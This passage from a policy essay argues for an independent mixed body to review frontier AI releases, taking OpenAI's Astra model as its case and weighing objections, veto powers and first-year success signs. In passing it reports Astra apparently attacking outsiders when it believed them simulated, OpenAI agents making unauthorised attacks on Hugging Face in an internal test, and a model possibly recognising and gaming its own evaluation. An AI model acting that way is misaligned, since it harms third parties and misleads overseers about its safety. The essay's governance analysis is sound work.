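The body has to time its work from the warning, because it may not know the release date. On 1 September OpenAI still declined to give a date for Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Two days later it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A contract could require ten working days' confidential notice to the subgroup. Astra's staged rollout would also have given the members a few more days in which a recommendation could still change who got access.

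By day 21 the members could have established which tests were complete, asked why the two tests of Astra's restraint might disagree, and identified the gaps in the evidence. The opinion would have listed as missing any outside results that arrived later. The members could not have produced their own estimate of the risk.

Other questions can be answered only after months of use. Nobody could know in August how often criminals would get past the safeguards or how much legitimate work the monitors would stop. The British institute was still testing whether Astra attacked outsiders only when it believed they were simulated. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. A December review could cover all this and would say where the August opinion had been wrong.

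### Objections and replies

Many releases come with much less warning than Astra's. According to a list by the blogger miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got GPT-5 four weeks before release, while the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger made the list with an AI model's help and asks readers to check the originals. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. A standing body can save time by studying a company's procedures between releases, so that it only has to examine what is new. If it gets fewer than ten working days, it should publish a notice that it could not form an opinion. But if most releases end with such a notice, the objection is right and the design has failed.

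Much of the danger also comes before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack and Astra's early results had made safeguards at every stage of training more urgent. Mehta covers internal models because staff usually have the most capable version first and few rules apply to it. The body should therefore receive Belfield's list before each large training run and an incident log every month. This would not guarantee an early warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. Outsiders reading a monthly log might have been just as slow, though they would have had less reason to assume all was well.

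Some findings are too dangerous to publish, and a body of 18 people with opposed interests may leak them. In 2011 the American biosecurity board advised leaving the methods out of two bird flu papers, but both appeared in full the next year, partly because nobody had a way to send the details only to the people who needed them. OpenAI withheld such details about Astra, describing the model's attacks on a browser and an operating system without naming the products, because the makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. The subgroup could do the same and set a date for reconsidering each omission. The drawback is that the other 13 members would have to accept some judgements without seeing the evidence.

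Few people are both competent to judge frontier models and independent of the companies that build them, but a mixed body doesn't need both qualities in every member. The Nord-Cotentin group had specialists who could calculate a radiation dose and a local critic who knew that people spread seaweed on their gardens. Similarly, a hospital's security chief may not know how to train a model but may know which systems nobody can repair quickly.

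A harder version of this objection is that soon nobody may be competent to evaluate these systems. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy but becomes ineffective once a system can game its own evaluation. The ratings are his judgement alone, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. Apollo's trouble with Astra is consistent with it. Adding members won't solve this problem, but the members can refuse to let a company present a good score as proof when the model may have recognised the test.

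Fessenheim's commission gives seats to German and Swiss neighbours, but an AI model can affect anyone with a computer, and no local commission can speak for a worldwide public. The body could reserve a third of its seats for people from outside the companies' home countries and take written questions from anywhere. Mulgan and colleagues would let member organisations nominate experts from around the world, as the climate panel does. These measures would not make the body representative of the world's public, and it should not claim to speak for humanity.

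Companies may use the body as cover. Axon showed that a firm can benefit from a respected board for years and ignore it when a decision matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that every laboratory would support the scheme they propose, and that investors would then assume the problem was under control. The body is harder to exploit if members sign their dissents and have a contract that lets them publish when the company breaches it. Members should also agree in advance what would make them resign.

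When some companies join a voluntary body, their competitors can still ignore it, and a company that publishes a model's weights may never have signed anything. The body can at least publish the names of companies that refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding terms should start only when a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign is not bound alone. They also cite New York's banks, which agreed to let a clearing house inspect them and expel any that failed, when there was no central bank to do so. But those banks needed the clearing house to do business, whereas an AI company would need the monitoring body only if customers, insurers or governments asked for its opinions, and no such opinions exist yet.

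### A veto, or evaluators alone

Some people would consider this body too weak whatever its design, because an opinion delivered on 28 August would have changed nothing if OpenAI had already decided to release. The company would lose money and perhaps its lead by waiting, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on others. If criminals used the model to break into a hospital, withdrawing it would not undo the damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't count warning or recommending as control, and expect lasting oversight to need licences and sanctions in law. They cite the 737 MAX, for which Boeing did some of the regulator's checking before two crashes killed 346 people.

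The case for a veto is strongest for published weights and for any release whose harm would be both large and irreversible. But a regulator with a veto would also need evidence, and would face the same unfinished tests and the same 27 days unless the law also let it stop the clock. It might also not use its power, as when the Swiss bank supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years but never took its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. Mehta warns that a government could use safety powers to punish companies it dislikes or to demand hidden access to their models. A monitoring body could both advise and criticise a regulator, so founding one now would not prevent a regulator from being given a veto later.

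Others think technical evaluators are enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, report a view within the industry that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question them, as auditors do with their accounts. Whether a safeguard blocks an attack is a technical matter, and a union delegate's opinion won't change the answer. Evaluators have already produced useful findings. The British institute discovered Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders, and the security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. A mixed body would take up some of these experts' scarce time and create more ways for secrets to leak.

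The argument is convincing for flaws that a company wants to fix, but less so where the tests are sound and people disagree about what to do. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. Evaluators can explain that difference, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a hospital should bear so that security teams get a better tool. A mixed body would add less if the companies gave evaluators enough time, freedom to publish and access to the release decision, but it would still let the people who bear the risk ask their own questions.

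### What to look for in the first year

The companies that sign might make half a dozen releases a year between them, too few for a meaningful success rate. Founders should instead list, before the first review, the particular events they will look for.

Good signs would include:

- a company changes a safeguard, a date or a published claim after a question that nobody else had asked, and the plan it lodged beforehand confirms the change;
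- the opinion arrives before the release in at least three cases out of four;
- a company answers a named dissent with evidence, and the dissenter withdraws or narrows the objection;
- the later review finds a mistake in one of the body's own opinions, and the members publish it;
- a second company joins without demanding weaker terms.

Bad signs would include:

- two opinions in a row appear after the model is already on sale;
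- the subgroup gets less than half the documents it requests, or only summaries of them;
- every opinion is unanimous and favourable, although the members were chosen because they disagree;
- a company quotes the body in its advertising and leaves its recommendations unanswered;
- the campaign groups leave, or stop sending anyone who reads the files.

If the first two bad signs both appear, the members should stop issuing opinions until the companies agree to better terms. A company that releases a model during that time could no longer suggest that the body had reviewed it.
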